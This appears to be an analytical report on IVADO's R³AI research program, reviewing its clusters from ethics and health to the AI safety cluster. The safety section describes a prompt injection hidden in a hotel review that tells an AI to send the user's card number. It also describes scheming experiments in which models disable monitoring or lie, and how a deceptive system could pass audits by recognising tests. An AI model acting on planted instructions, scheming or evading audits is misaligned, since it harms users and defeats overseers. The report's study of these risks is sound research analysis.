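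Foutse Khomh, one of R4's original leaders, approaches the problem from software engineering. He holds a chair in quality assurance for machine-learning software, funded by IVADO and Quebec's research agency under a program that began in 2019. In its impact report, IVADO credits the chair with 52 publications, tools that help the aircraft maker Bombardier with design, and a project that found flaws in code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. IVADO doesn't state how many flaws the project found or how serious they were, so its summary is better evidence of activity than of safer software.

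### Ethics inside organizations

Joé Martineau of HEC Montréal, one of R5's original leaders, directs the Chair in Organizational Ethics and AI Governance. HEC Montréal launched it on 3 December 2024 with IVADO, the HEC foundation and Confiance IA, a Quebec industry consortium on trustworthy AI. The chair is meant to help organizations better handle the ethical problems AI creates, through theory and practical advice.

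Martineau also works with Dominic Martin and Allison Marchildon on an R5 project about how ethical competence develops in response to AI. For example, a recruiter whose software ranks applicants lower for career breaks has to notice the pattern, see that it will hurt mothers in particular, and know who can switch the software off, which takes more than knowing a code of conduct. IVADO lists the project as ongoing and reports no findings on its project page. Whatever the results, training individuals has limits, because a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling jobs quickly may understand the problem and still say nothing.

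Martin and Martineau are studying "autonomous organizations" and the future ownership and governance of companies with Michel Magnan of Concordia University. Company law assumes that people make the important decisions and can answer for them. If AI agents set a firm's prices, hired its contractors and moved its money, its directors could be responsible for thousands of decisions that none of them had seen. A firm could also grow very large with hardly any employees to object, leak information or resign, which would remove one of the usual checks on its owners.

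### Co-construction with communities

The R5 cluster aims to build lasting co-construction relationships with First Peoples and marginalized groups, in which researchers design projects together with the people they affect. In its October 2024 slides, the cluster also planned a method for building trust, alternatives to the usual academic "deliverables", and new ways to judge whether the results had any impact.

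Whether this gives communities any real influence depends on who takes part, at what stage, and what they can change. R5's calls for projects leave these decisions to the applicants. Applicants have to describe the expected outcomes for "IVADO and the community" and their EDI considerations. But the selection criteria are fit with the cluster's research, an interdisciplinary approach and scientific quality, so a team could be selected without a community partner.

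IVADO acknowledges that building trust with First Peoples can take time, yet the grant lasts one year and isn't renewable. Applications for the second call closed on 17 October 2025 and projects began in January 2026, according to the French version of the call (IVADO, 2025). A team that didn't already know the community could easily spend half the grant getting to know it.

The people behind the photo-tagging research have described a procedure in more detail. On 25 June 2026 they held a workshop in Montreal at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. FAccT's *Common Ground* (2026) describes a session for researchers, practitioners and members of LGBTQIA2S+ communities, based on documented cases of harm by algorithms. It had three phases:

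1. Participants discussed a case from their own experience and identified who was involved, what people already do about the problem and what gets in the way.
2. They took on assigned roles, such as policymaker or the person an algorithm judges, and looked at the case again.
3. They agreed on which responses deserved priority.

Workshop participants could contribute to a public collection of strategies, a joint position paper and broad priorities for future research, according to FAccT. The organizers included Aïvodji, Bhange, Creager, Pullen Sansfaçon and members of the group Queer in AI. They credited Pullen Sansfaçon's research chair and Queer in AI but not IVADO, so although the workshop came from R5's researchers, it is unclear whether R5 funded it.

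No public account seems to show that co-construction in R5 has changed a technical project. The workshop came a month after *Test-Time Collective Action* appeared, too late to affect its design. The paper's test on faces used a classifier that sorts people into male and female. Bhange and colleagues cite the argument that such systems harm trans people however accurate they are, because they treat gender as binary and visible from outside. Had trans people taken part earlier, they might have asked for a different test. They can still influence the next study, and the team is surveying LGBTQIA2S+ communities about algorithmic harm and how much power they feel they have over it.

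The same questions apply to R5's project with Huron-Wendat stories. Alexander Chung of Université Laval, François Bastien of the University of Victoria and Dominic Ste-Marie are using AI to reconnect the nation's myths and legends with the places they describe. IVADO's project list gives the title and the team, but not who chooses the stories or whether the nation can withdraw one. Both points should be settled before any training starts, because a story is much harder to remove from a trained model than from a database.

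### The science of AI adoption

The grant's "science of AI adoption" falls mainly to the R4 cluster. Its mandate is to study what drives people to adopt AI, detect reactions they may not be aware of, and connect those reactions to developers' design choices. Pierre-Majorique Léger, one of the cluster's original leaders, works at HEC Montréal's Tech3lab. Under an earlier IVADO grant, his team used neuroscience to study how people experience AI and worked with Quebec's automobile insurance board and the tutoring service Alloprof.

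A study of this kind might give two groups of nurses the same AI advice, but show only one group how confident the system is. Researchers could track where the nurses look, how stressed they become and whether they catch the system's mistakes. A hospital could use the results to get nurses to use the system more, or to help them recognize when to ignore it. If nurses already follow 95 per cent of the advice from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, the hospital needs the second, because the nurses are following some wrong advice.

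In R4, Thang Le Dinh studies how small businesses can adopt AI responsibly, while Antoine Grenier Ouimet studies people who are forced to use language models. Vera Bekes and Nizar Bouguila are testing whether greater transparency makes vulnerable people less likely to trust AI too much. The cluster is also concerned about the erosion of skills and "microsurveillance" of employees. In R5, the title of a project by Gaëlle Cachat-Rosset translates roughly as promoting acceptance of AI, and the ability to use it, among the people it discriminates against. Helping these people use AI may well be valuable, but they could reasonably want the discrimination to end before they are encouraged to accept the technology.

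IVADO is open to the criticism that it can't judge neutrally whether organizations should adopt AI, because promoting adoption is part of its business. In February 2025, IVADO (2025) announced a partnership to speed up adoption by Quebec companies through PARTENAR-IA, a province-funded program. It offered the companies expertise developed through R³AI, and its partnerships director called the supported projects "genuine growth drivers for any company". The headline figures in its impact report count people trained and joint projects with companies, so they would not include cases where an adviser talked a company out of a bad purchase.

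IVADO holds that adoption and protection can support each other. R4's stated vision is to overcome the "traditional opposition between innovation and regulation" with business and governance models that suit industry, public institutions and the public, including groups that AI could disqualify. IVADO calls this a complex search for balance.

Researchers need access to workplaces to study over-trust or workplace surveillance, and partnerships with companies provide it. The money doesn't seem to stop researchers from reaching unwelcome conclusions. For example, Bhange and colleagues, with R³AI support, wrote that correcting a system's errors isn't enough when its task is itself harmful, and that people may need to refuse the system or opt out.

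One program can fund both kinds of research, but that doesn't make IVADO a suitable judge of particular deployments. A researcher may conclude that a hospital shouldn't buy a tool, but nothing in R4's or R5's published mandates requires IVADO's advisers to consider that conclusion when they help a company plan its project. IVADO could ask reviewers with no stake in a project to assess it before it starts, and publish how many they rejected. If they rejected none for years, the critics would have a strong case.

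### Concentrated power and more capable AI

R4's original mandate covered concentrated power and increasingly powerful AI, but the cluster's current objectives mention neither, and none of its 14 project titles refers to concentration of power. Several projects deal with parts of the problem. Pierre Larouche, Khomh and Dalia Gesualdi-Fecteau are developing a "toolbox" for experiments in AI governance, and AJung Moon and Larouche are looking for gaps in how Canada governs robots and other AI with a physical body. IVADO's project page doesn't report results for either project.

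Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working on a statistical framework for rare failures of language models, which matter more as more people use a system. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After a thousand clean tests, the rate could therefore still be about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures a day for a system used a million times daily. A regulator who wanted to rule out a failure rate as high as one in a million would need about three million clean tests, unless better statistical methods can extract more information from each test.

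Two papers on Aïvodji's Mila page deal with AI agents, though their link to R³AI funding is uncertain. *Challenges in Using LLM Agents to Validate Agent Governance* considers testing rules on simulated agents before applying them to real ones. It warns that researchers may have no real outcomes to compare with the simulation, may mistake quirks of the simulation for real behaviour, and may need people's consent to use their data or replace them with software. *Loose Lips* tested seven openly available models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families on 4,410 conversations between two agents that handled private information. More capable models leaked more of it, and leaks rose by up to three times when conversations went from one turn to six. These models are well behind today's best, so the pattern may not hold for newer systems. If it does, privacy rules that work for one generation of agents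 could fail as agents become more capable.

IVADO has done its most direct work on democracy outside the two clusters' project lists. In autumn 2024 it worked with CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI, on the report *AI and Democracy*, meant to help public bodies and civil society deal with political and electoral uses of AI. It also began work on policy recommendations with the University of Ottawa, including a retreat in Rome that December on protecting elections. Election integrity is narrower than the problem in R4's mandate, because a country could keep its elections free of deepfakes and still depend on two or three companies for the AI that runs its hospitals, banks and ministries.

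## Health, environment, molecules and supply chains

Four clusters apply AI to molecules and materials (R6), the environment (R7), health care (R8), and supply chains and transport (R9). At IVADO's October 2024 forum, only the leaders of R7 and R9 explained what "robust", "reasoning" and "responsible" mean in their fields. The R6 and R8 presentations laid out research plans, from which the meanings are fairly easy to work out.

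### Supply chains under disruption

R9's leaders want forecasts that stay accurate when the data change, and decisions that still work when the forecasts are wrong. For example, a grocer may have to choose between buying all its milk from a dairy whose workers sometimes strike and splitting the order between that dairy and another.

| Plan | Cost in a normal month | Cost in a strike month | Average cost, 5% strike risk | Average cost, 10% strike risk |
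|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dairy | C$100,000 | C$250,000 | C$107,500 | C$115,000 |
| Two dairies | C$110,000 | C$130,000 | C$111,000 | C$112,000 |

Ordering from one dairy is cheaper on average than splitting the order if the monthly risk of a strike is below about 7.7 per cent. A grocer who has seen two strikes in 40 months would estimate the risk at 5 per cent, but could easily have seen the same number if the true risk were 10 per cent. Splitting the order is the robust decision because it costs little more if the estimate is right and avoids a very bad month if it is wrong.

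In the slides IVADO published from the forum, R9's leaders accept this kind of trade, giving up a little optimality for results that are more stable and easier to interpret, which they say is closer to human reasoning. An explanation here is a reason that a manager can check, such as "we pay C$3,500 more in an average month so that a strike costs us C$120,000 less". R9's leaders also have a practical reason to want explanations, since they list managers ignoring a system's recommendations as one way the usual methods fail.

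Under "responsible", R9's leaders want good compromises between customers, suppliers, employees, shareholders, the public and governments. Theirs is the longest list of interested parties among the four clusters, but they do not explain how to weigh one group against another. For example, the second dairy would welcome the grocer's order, but customers might have to pay more for milk.

### Forest maps from Canada to the tropics

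R7's leaders define robust AI as generalizing across space, time and biological diversity. Their examples are boreal and temperate forests in Canada and tropical forests in Panama and Brazil. For a model trained to identify Canadian trees in drone images, moving to Panama is harder than adapting to a change of light or camera, because many of the species there never appeared in its training data. If the model can only choose among Canadian species, it will misidentify every new species. A robust system should at least label the tree as unknown.

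R7's mandate from IVADO includes a partial remedy, which is to send drones where more data would most reduce a model's uncertainty, for example about how much carbon the vegetation will store. This is a form of active learning, in which a system helps choose the data it learns from. It depends on the model being uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. If the model labels a Panamanian tree as a maple with high confidence, the system would not send a drone back for more data.

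"Reasoning" means modelling ecological causes well enough to guide action. A map can show that a tree species is disappearing from a valley, but a park manager needs to know whether drought, insects or logging is the cause. To R7's leaders, "responsible" means that researchers consider the needs of affected communities. They gave the example of the Łı́ı́dlı̨ı̨ Kų́ę́ First Nation, showing photographs from before and after a fire and from a 2024 reopening ceremony. A community recovering from a fire may care more about the next fire than about the carbon totals that interest climate scientists, so it matters that researchers ask the community before choosing what to map.

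### The search for antibiotics

R6 wants to replace brute-force screening of molecules with a more targeted search. Its plan for antibiotics has three stages:

1. Researchers train a model to predict which molecules will kill bacteria.
2. A generative model, such as a GFlowNet, proposes new candidates that the predictor scores highly.
3. Laboratory tests check the candidates, and the results improve the predictor.

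The cluster plans to use the same cycle to look for solid electrolytes that would make batteries safer.

The robustness problem comes from the search. A hospital model receives data from unfamiliar patients by chance, but a generative model searches for molecules with high predicted scores, including scores that are too high. If the predictor overrates molecules with a certain ring of atoms, the generator will propose many of them. R6's researchers plan to measure the predictor's uncertainty. The laboratory tests should also expose many of its errors, but only for the candidates that chemists make.

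A useful explanation would identify how a molecule kills the bacterium, since a chemist could then predict side effects or modify the molecule if bacteria became resistant. R6's original mandate included causal models of drug targets, genes and proteins, which could provide such an explanation. Its leaders did not name any outside groups to consult. Doctors who treat resistant infections and experts on chemical and biological weapons would be obvious choices.

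Those experts matter because a tool for designing medicines can also design poisons. Drug designers usually train a generator to avoid toxic molecules, but someone with bad intentions could reward toxicity instead. Turning the resulting candidates into a weapon would still take skill, ingredients and equipment. However, R6's mandate also includes finding better ways to synthesize molecules, and its leaders want to make the experimental process autonomous. Success at both would lower those practical barriers.

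R6's mandate and forum slides do not mention misuse. The safety cluster's mandate covers the exploitation of AI by criminals, terrorist groups and rogue states, and its leaders listed R6 among the clusters linked to their own. R6's leaders listed only R7 and R9. The safety cluster's planned work on adversaries was about language-model agents that browse the web, and none of its first projects was about molecules.

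The two clusters could fix this fairly easily, because Yoshua Bengio, Audrey Durand, Sarath Chandar and Siamak Ravanbakhsh belong to both. They could decide before a project starts which models and toxicity data are safe to publish. The danger is a good reason for IVADO to assign someone to check this, but not to stop looking for antibiotics, because drug-resistant infections make new ones more necessary and many other laboratories have similar tools.

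### Hospital models and new patients

R8 began with a mandate to study how people develop, adopt and judge AI in health care. By October 2024 its leaders planned to put multimodal foundation models into Quebec's health system, using scans, test results, doctors' notes and other data. They still intended to develop a way to evaluate the models from the perspective of users, organizations and the health system.

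They described this as the third step in a progression. Projects that IVADO funded earlier had first shown that medical AI was feasible for one group of patients, and later ones had worked on models that generalize across a network of hospitals. R³AI would extend the work to the whole health system. IVADO's *Healthcare Systems* notes that a universal public system has data on a large part of the population. This should help with robustness, since a model trained on data from most Quebecers will encounter fewer unfamiliar kinds of patients in Quebec. Broad coverage won't help much with groups that doctors have often misdiagnosed, because the model will learn from the mistaken records.

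Some of R8's projects deal with such groups. IVADO's *Appel à participation R8* (2026) lists one by Venkata Manem on racial disparities in cancer care and another by Samira Rahimi on detecting cardiovascular risk in women. Average accuracy is a poor measure of robustness for these patients, because a model can improve on average while getting worse for them.

### Screening for potential organ donors

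One of R8's five lines of research is finding potential organ donors in intensive care. In 2021, 250 people in Canada died while waiting for an organ, and studies suggest that hospitals fail to identify or refer 30 to 60 per cent of potential donors. Michaël Chassé, an intensive-care doctor and one of R8's leaders, told the forum about a neural network that could flag such patients automatically. On his slide, the network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.948, compared with 0.941 for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

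A ROC curve shows how many real cases a model catches, and how many false alarms it raises, at every possible cutoff for its score. The area under it has a simple interpretation:

AUC = P(a random potential donor scores higher than a random other patient)

Ties count as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The slide's gap of 0.007 means the network ranks about seven more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly.

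Sauthier, Bouchakri and colleagues, including Chassé, published the study in 2023 as *Automated screening of potential organ donors using a temporal machine learning model*. They used the records of 19,067 intensive-care patients at one hospital, the Centre hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal, 397 of whom were potential donors. Both models used 103 kinds of laboratory test, the medical specialty in charge of the patient and whether anyone had ordered a head scan.

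The network used the last 72 hours of test results, divided into nine eight-hour blocks. One part learned to compress and reconstruct the results of 16,213 patients who were not donors, so that donors would stand out as unusual. Another part then classified the compressed data. The logistic model used only the latest result of each test. It multiplies each result by a fixed weight and adds the products, so a doctor can see which results raised a patient's score.

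The published gap is larger than the one on the slide. An earlier conference poster by Sauthier, Bouchakri and colleagues reported a smaller gap. The scaled Brier score in the table measures how accurate the predicted probabilities are. A model gets 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than giving everyone the average risk.

| Version | AUC, network | AUC, logistic | Brier, network | Brier, logistic |
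|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 poster | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.313 | 0.432 |
| 2023 article | 0.966 | 0.940 | 0.481 | 0.352 |
| October 2024 slide | 0.948 | 0.941 | 0.428 | 0.401 |

The slide's figures match neither publication and may come from another version of the models. The models' confidence intervals overlap every time, but a real difference is still possible because both models scored the same patients. In the article's direct comparison, an AUC gap of 0.026 was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). But the network's advantage is not very stable, since the test group contained only 80 potential donors and the logistic model had the better Brier score in 2020.

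Hospitals have to choose a cutoff, and that choice matters more than the AUC. At the cutoff Sauthier and colleagues had set in advance, both models found 67 of the 80 potential donors, or 84 per cent. The network raised 42 false alarms and the logistic model 37. The researchers had aimed to find 90 per cent of donors, so even new patients from the same hospital differed somewhat from the training data.

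Only about 2 per cent of intensive-care patients are potential donors. The next table applies the study's error rates to 1,000 typical intensive-care patients, about 21 of whom would be potential donors.

| Cutoff | Donors found | False alarms, network | False alarms, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in advance | About 18 | About 72 | About 65 |
| Lowered to find 90% | About 19 | About 117 | About 255 |

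A hospital satisfied with the first cutoff has no reason to choose the network. If it wants to miss as few donors as possible, the network would save staff from checking well over 100 extra records per 1,000 patients. But the researchers found the lower cutoffs by looking at the test results, so these figures may be too optimistic.

Sauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also wasn't entirely fair to the logistic model, since only the network was given data on how each patient's results had changed over three days. The network did better in simulated predictions made 24 and 48 hours before the end of a patient's stay, when an early warning is most useful, but the extra data may explain that as well. A logistic model that included the recent trend in each test might close much of the gap and still be easy to inspect.

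So the slide's gap of 0.007 doesn't justify the less transparent model, and the published results justify it only if better logistic models also fail at the lower cutoff. Transparency matters less here than in some other decisions because an alert only prompts a doctor to look at the patient's record, but it matters more when a second hospital wants to adopt the tool. Doctors order different tests for someone they already consider a donor, and a model can learn to recognize those habits instead of the illness. Sauthier and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out rarely ordered tests and keeping only one result per eight-hour block. But of the 80 donors in the test group, 36 had come from other hospitals specifically for organ retrieval, and only five were potential donors whom doctors had not referred, the group the tool is meant to find.

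When the Canadian Donation and Transplantation Research Program (CDTRP) interviewed Chassé about the article for *Spotlight paper in Nature Scientific Reports*, he said that such models were not ready for clinical use and needed testing on current patients in several hospitals. CDTRP (2024) later announced a grant for his team to test the network in real time and study what would help or hinder its use. That trial is at the same Montreal hospital, so it can't show whether the network works elsewhere.

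*Identification of patients at high risk for brain death*, a study from outside IVADO, shows what such a trial might find. It prospectively tested DETECT, a tool that automatically looks for warning signs in patients with acute brain injuries. DETECT flagged 54 patients, including every patient doctors later confirmed as brain-dead. Thirty of those flagged died in neurocritical care, and seven of these became donors. The other 24 left the unit alive, 12 of them for rehabilitation.

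Those 24 patients are the best reason to consult patients and families as well as doctors before a hospital installs a donor alert. Families will want to know that an alert can't influence how hard doctors try to save someone. A hospital could, for example, send alerts only to donation staff who take no part in treatment. Chassé also said the ethics and acceptability of the practice needed more study.

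R³AI did not fund the original model. The poster dates from 2020, and the article appeared less than a month after the government announced the R³AI award. IVADO's earlier grant may have supported the work, but that is unconfirmed.

### General tests of robustness and ordinary applied research

To test a general claim about robust AI, researchers would have to compare methods based on different assumptions about what stays the same when a model is used in a new place. The donor study is good applied research, but it doesn't test such a claim because its training and test patients came from the same hospital. R7 is better suited to this because its researchers could train several models on Canadian forests, test them in Panama and Brazil, and see whether the causal ones lose less accuracy than the others.

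The best-known results from these teams are also mainly applied, and IVADO credits them to its earlier strategic funding program. Étienne Laliberté's group, which uses drones and AI to map forests, contributed to Limelight Rainforest's victory in the XPRIZE Rainforest competition in Brazil in 2024. The win is good evidence that the methods are useful in the tropics, but a prize for a whole team doesn't show how well a model trained in Canada would perform there without new data.

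Erick Delage, Yossiri Adulyasak and Emma Frejinger, who now help lead R9, developed models for evacuating towns during forest fires that account for traffic jams. They worked with Quebec's forest-fire agency and the authorities of Chibougamau, Sept-Îles and Lebel-sur-Quévillon, and checked the models against real data. IVADO doesn't report how much time the plans would save, or how they perform if a fire unexpectedly closes a road.

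Applied work can still produce general methods. R6's leaders argue that tackling the difficulties of discovering molecules and materials advances AI itself. GFlowNets are evidence for this, since Bengio's group developed the method with molecule design in mind. But such advances usually take long projects, and R8's 2026 call offers up to C$25,000 for one year, at least 80 per cent of it for salaries. That could pay a student to adapt a model for one hospital, but probably not to obtain records from five hospitals and test where the model fails.

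## The AI safety and alignment cluster

R10 is the only one of the ten clusters whose mandate mentions losing control of AI. Its leaders are Yoshua Bengio, Christopher Pal and Dhanya Sridhar, a computer scientist at Université de Montréal who works on causal models. Twelve other researchers belong to it.

### A late addition

R10 was not a separate cluster in the plan that won the federal grant. In IVADO's *2022-2023 Activity Report*, Luc Vinet wrote that work had begun on "the nine clusters" at the core of the program. The report covers the year to March 2023, but IVADO must have finished it in October 2023 or later, because it mentions the scientific co-directors appointed that month. IVADO's February 2024 brochure gave the number of clusters as nine in one place and ten in another, and on 27 March IVADO named the leaders of all ten, including R10.

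The tenth cluster was almost certainly safety, because the original nine, R1 to R9, covered other themes. India Education Diary's *Université de Montréal project secures major grant for AI research*, a reprint of the university's article on the award, lists eight of them: neuroscience, machine learning, language, the environment, molecules, health, EDI and supply chains. In the activity report, Marie-Josée Hébert also mentions the ninth, implementation science.

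IVADO does not appear to have explained why it added R10. Bengio was turning towards safety at the time. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, he signed an open letter about the dangers of unrestrained AI development. In November, as he recounts on his website, he became chair of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, with a panel of experts from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. He would have been an obvious person to propose a safety cluster, but no public document seems to show that he did. Vinet, by contrast, wrote that the open letter made it even more evident that the existing plan was timely.

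The application may also have included some safety research under other headings. R4's mandate, for example, is partly to "clearly define trustworthy and safe AI". IVADO describes all ten clusters as carrying out the research proposed in the application, and IVADO (2026) treats all ten themes as part of its commitment to the federal fund. Either the application already included safety research, or IVADO and the fund agreed to add it later. The full application would show which, but it doesn't seem to be public.

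When the federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, IVADO's *Mobilizing for safe AI* (2024) described a commitment to AI safety research going back to the consortium's beginnings, citing reliable algorithms, data protection and ethical governance as examples. IVADO did fund such work early on, but alignment and loss of control had no dedicated cluster until R10.

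### From the mandate to the research plan

IVADO gave R10 a mandate to help build AI systems that are safe, controllable and "aligned with intentions and instructions from their designers". The cluster should also deal with the possible future loss of control of very powerful AI, and consider how to keep criminals, terrorist groups and rogue states from exploiting AI.

By the October 2024 forum the leaders had turned this into four lines of research, which IVADO calls axes:

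1. Biases and unsafe behaviour in language models, in agents that use the web, and in agents that act in the physical world.
2. Explanations of what black-box systems do.
3. Symbolic world models, which describe how the world works using explicit parts and rules that a person can read.
4. Safe behaviour when several AI agents deal with one another.

The cluster's current page, IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI*, lists three axes because the former second and third axes are now one, on interpretability. This merger changed little compared with the earlier shift between the mandate and the plan. The first axis is explicitly about "short-term harms", and no axis has loss of control or deliberate misuse as its main subject.

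On the same page, the program's leaders warn that future agents may deceive and manipulate people, and that signs of this are already appearing. They also cite researchers who see a growing risk of catastrophic harm. But these dangers are mostly a reason for doing the research, which is about today's language models and agents.

### The projects by question

IVADO lists 12 projects but gives only their titles and researchers. The leaders' slides from the forum supply the questions behind most of them.

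| Question | Projects |
|---|---|
| Is the model biased? | Evaluating LLM biases |
| Can an attacker take over an agent? | Vulnerabilities in web agents |
| Does an agent act safely in unfamiliar conditions? | Robust autonomous agents |
| Why does a system act as it does? | Faithfulness of LLM self-explanations; generative models for symbolic models; efficient posterior inference; visualizing explainability tools; transparent instruments in data sensification; statistical guarantees for interpretable reasoning |
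| Do agents behave well together? | Robust multi-agent learning |
| Does a system secretly pursue its own aims? | AI "scheming" replication |
| Unclear from the title | Graph-based reasoning for safer AI systems |

**Bias.** Gauthier Gidel and Aaron Courville lead the project on bias. One question on the slides is whether current alignment methods make a model's answers too uniform. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model favour the kinds they rate highly. Suppose 60 per cent of raters like formal wedding speeches and 40 per cent like funny ones. A model trained only for the best average rating may write a formal speech every time, so the 40 per cent never get what they want, even though the training worked as designed. On political or religious questions, the same effect could leave a minority's views out of the model's answers.

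**Web agents.** Gidel, Courville, Pal and Siva Reddy study agents that browse the web. Such an agent reads pages written by strangers and can mistake the text for instructions. A hotel review could include an instruction for any AI that reads it to send the user's card number to a certain address. The leaders want to know why neural networks are so easy to fool, and whether a system could estimate how likely each request is to make it fail, then refuse the riskiest ones. They are also interested in training agents against opponents that adapt, including other AI agents that discover new attacks by themselves.

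Courville and Pal's project on autonomous agents is the closest to the "robust" part of R³AI. The slides suggest using simulated driving to study failures in unfamiliar conditions, such as a car misreading an unusual junction, because nobody gets hurt in a simulator.

Half of the projects are on interpretability. Sarath Chandar, Foutse Khomh and Pal are trying to make language models' explanations of their answers more faithful, meaning closer to what actually produced those answers. One test is to change the factor a model cites and see whether its answer changes. If a model gives low income as its reason for refusing a loan, researchers can double the income on the application. If the model still refuses, income probably wasn't the deciding factor. The leaders also proposed training a second network to judge whether the first one's explanations are consistent. This could catch contradictory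 explanations, but not a false explanation that the model gives every time.

Two of Bengio's projects take a different approach, which is to build systems that people can understand from the start. Christian Gagné, Sridhar and Bengio are working on generative models that produce symbolic models, and Siamak Ravanbakhsh and Bengio on faster ways to find the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible model after seeing the data. This could help with another question on the slides, how to estimate reliably that an action would break a safety rule. If M stands for a possible model of the world, then

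P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, M) × P(M | data)

where the sum runs over all the models that fit the data.

An AI agent in an office might plan to delete an old folder to free up space. Two models of the company's computers fit everything the agent has observed. In the first, which has probability 0.9, nobody uses the folder. In the second, which has probability 0.1, the payroll program reads it once a month. Deleting the folder would do harm only if the second model is right, so the probability of harm is 0.1. An agent that kept only the likelier model would put the risk at zero and delete the folder, while one that kept both and had to ask about any risk above 1 per cent would check with someone first.

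A realistic system has far too many possible models to add up. Ravanbakhsh and Bengio's project is meant to reduce the work by using symmetries. If a model has ten hidden variables with interchangeable labels, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to label them, and every version makes the same predictions. A method that treats these versions as one model has much less to search. It still can't estimate a danger that none of its candidate models includes.

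The other interpretability projects have one researcher each. Nora Boulahia-Cuppens works on visualizing explainability tools for deep networks, Pascal Germain on statistical guarantees for language models' reasoning, and Tegan Maharaj on "data sensification", a term that usually means presenting data through senses such as hearing and touch. Reihaneh Rabbany's project on graph-based reasoning may also count as interpretability work.

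Audrey Durand, Sridhar and Courville study what happens when agents learn from one another. The slides mention manipulation in negotiations and feedback loops that designers overlook. Suppose two shops use pricing agents, and each agent always sets its price 1 per cent above the other's. Neither rule looks dangerous on its own, but after 70 moves the price has doubled. Testing each agent separately would miss the problem. Sridhar plans to find out whether agents that understand causes are less likely to fall into such loops.

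An AI system schemes when it covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. In a typical experiment, researchers give a model a goal, let it discover that its operators plan to replace it, and see whether it disables the monitoring software or lies about what it has done. David Krueger of Université de Montréal leads R10's project to replicate research on scheming. IVADO doesn't specify which studies he is replicating, or list him among the cluster's members. None of the questions from the October 2024 forum was about scheming, so the project was probably added later.

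Replication is useful because small details can change the result. A model told to achieve its goal "at all costs" may lie because it takes this as permission, and a model that treats the situation as a story may play the villain. The behaviour is weaker evidence of hidden aims if it disappears when researchers reword the instructions, and it gives developers more reason to worry if it persists across many wordings and appears in several models.

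### Parts of the mandate without a project

The first part of the mandate is about systems that do what their designers intend, and the projects cover it fairly well. The research on bias, robustness and multi-agent behaviour deals with systems that do something their designers didn't want.

Control gets much less coverage. No project title refers to shutting down an agent, limiting its permissions, or monitoring it while it works. Interpretability could help with monitoring, since a system is easier to supervise when its reasons are visible. But interpretability alone wouldn't stop an agent from copying itself to another server. Preventing that also requires designing permissions and alarms.

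Krueger's project is the only one that clearly deals with how people might lose control of an AI system. It should help establish whether current models scheme under test conditions. Judging by its title, it isn't about preventing scheming.

The cluster's largest gap is in its coverage of misuse. The web-agent project protects honest users from criminals who attack their agents, but it doesn't address criminals who themselves ask a model to write fraudulent messages or plan an attack on a power grid. Making agents harder to hijack may even help these criminals, because the police or the intended victims would find it harder to interfere with the criminals' agents. No listed project is about terrorist groups or rogue states.

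These titles are too short to show everything a project covers, and a researcher could study misuse under "unsafe behaviors". R10's members also do safety research that is not on the cluster's list. Still, since the mandate mentions terrorist groups and rogue states, at least one project should be visibly about them.

The cluster also expects to play "a key role in advising the government" on AI safety. In November 2024 IVADO offered to work closely with the new Canadian AI Safety Institute. Its announcement listed the research institute CIFAR, the National Research Council and three AI institutes, including Mila, as supporting organizations, but not IVADO. R10's members may therefore have more influence on the Safety Institute through Mila than through the cluster.

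### Misalignment as a link between present and future harms

In R10's mandate, IVADO connects bias and loss of control through misalignment, the gap between what people intend and what an AI system does. It places misalignment "at the heart of many current harms", particularly violations of the rights of marginalized groups, and calls it the central concern about losing control of very powerful AI. If this is right, studying biased language models also helps researchers prepare for more dangerous systems.

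The connection is strongest when a system has learned the wrong goal by accident. Suppose a company trains a recruiting model on its past hiring decisions. The company wants good employees, but the data only show whom managers chose, so the model learns to favor people who resemble existing staff. The CoinRun agent went wrong for a similar reason. An AI system that controls a company's money could have the same fault, with worse consequences.

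The remedies for the CoinRun agent's fault, such as more varied training data, could help the recruiting model too. For example, the company could add records of excellent employees with unusual backgrounds.

The connection fails when the designers' intentions are the problem. The mandate first refers to the intentions of "designers" and then to "human intentions", as if these were the same, but the people a system harms usually didn't design it. In the earlier example of the bank that wants to turn down applicants from poor districts, better alignment would only make the discrimination more reliable. It would also make a terrorist's AI assistant more obedient. IVADO partly recognizes this by treating exploitation by bad actors as an additional problem in the mandate.

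Deception is another important difference. An ordinary biased model doesn't know that an auditor is testing it, so the auditor can discover its faults by running enough tests. A scheming system may recognize some tests and behave well in them. Suppose a system misbehaves in a share p of ordinary cases, but recognizes a share r of the tests and always passes those. The chance that n independent tests catch it at least once is

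1 − (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and 500 tests, the results are:

| Share of tests the system recognizes | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3% |
| 95% | 22.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

An audit of 500 tests would probably find nothing wrong with a deceptive system that recognizes 95 per cent of them, though an auditor used to checking recruiting models would consider that number plenty. More tests of the same kind would help a little, but making the tests harder to recognize or examining the system's internal workings would help more. This is a good argument for R10's emphasis on interpretability, but it applies only to deception, because outcome statistics are usually enough to show that something is wrong with an ordinary biased model.

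People also have more chances to correct bias. Rejected applicants can complain, a court can order compensation, and the company can retrain its model, though these remedies often come too late for the people affected. An AI system that resisted correction could prevent people from using them, so researchers would need to solve more of the problem before anyone deployed it.

Research on present harms is therefore useful practice for part of the loss-of-control problem, but it can't replace research on control and deception. It doesn't cover all present harms either, because many have legal and political causes that R10 would need help from ethicists, lawyers and the affected communities to address. At the October 2024 forum, R10's leaders listed links with R2, R3, R4 and R6 but not with R5, the cluster on ethics, EDI and Indigenous engagement. The omission is surprising because R10's mandate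 gives the rights of marginalized groups as its main example of present harm. The connection would be easy to make, since Courville and Rabbany belong to both clusters.

### The cluster after 2026

R10's first phase ends in 2026. IVADO has to keep funding safety as a theme, but a different team could win the money.

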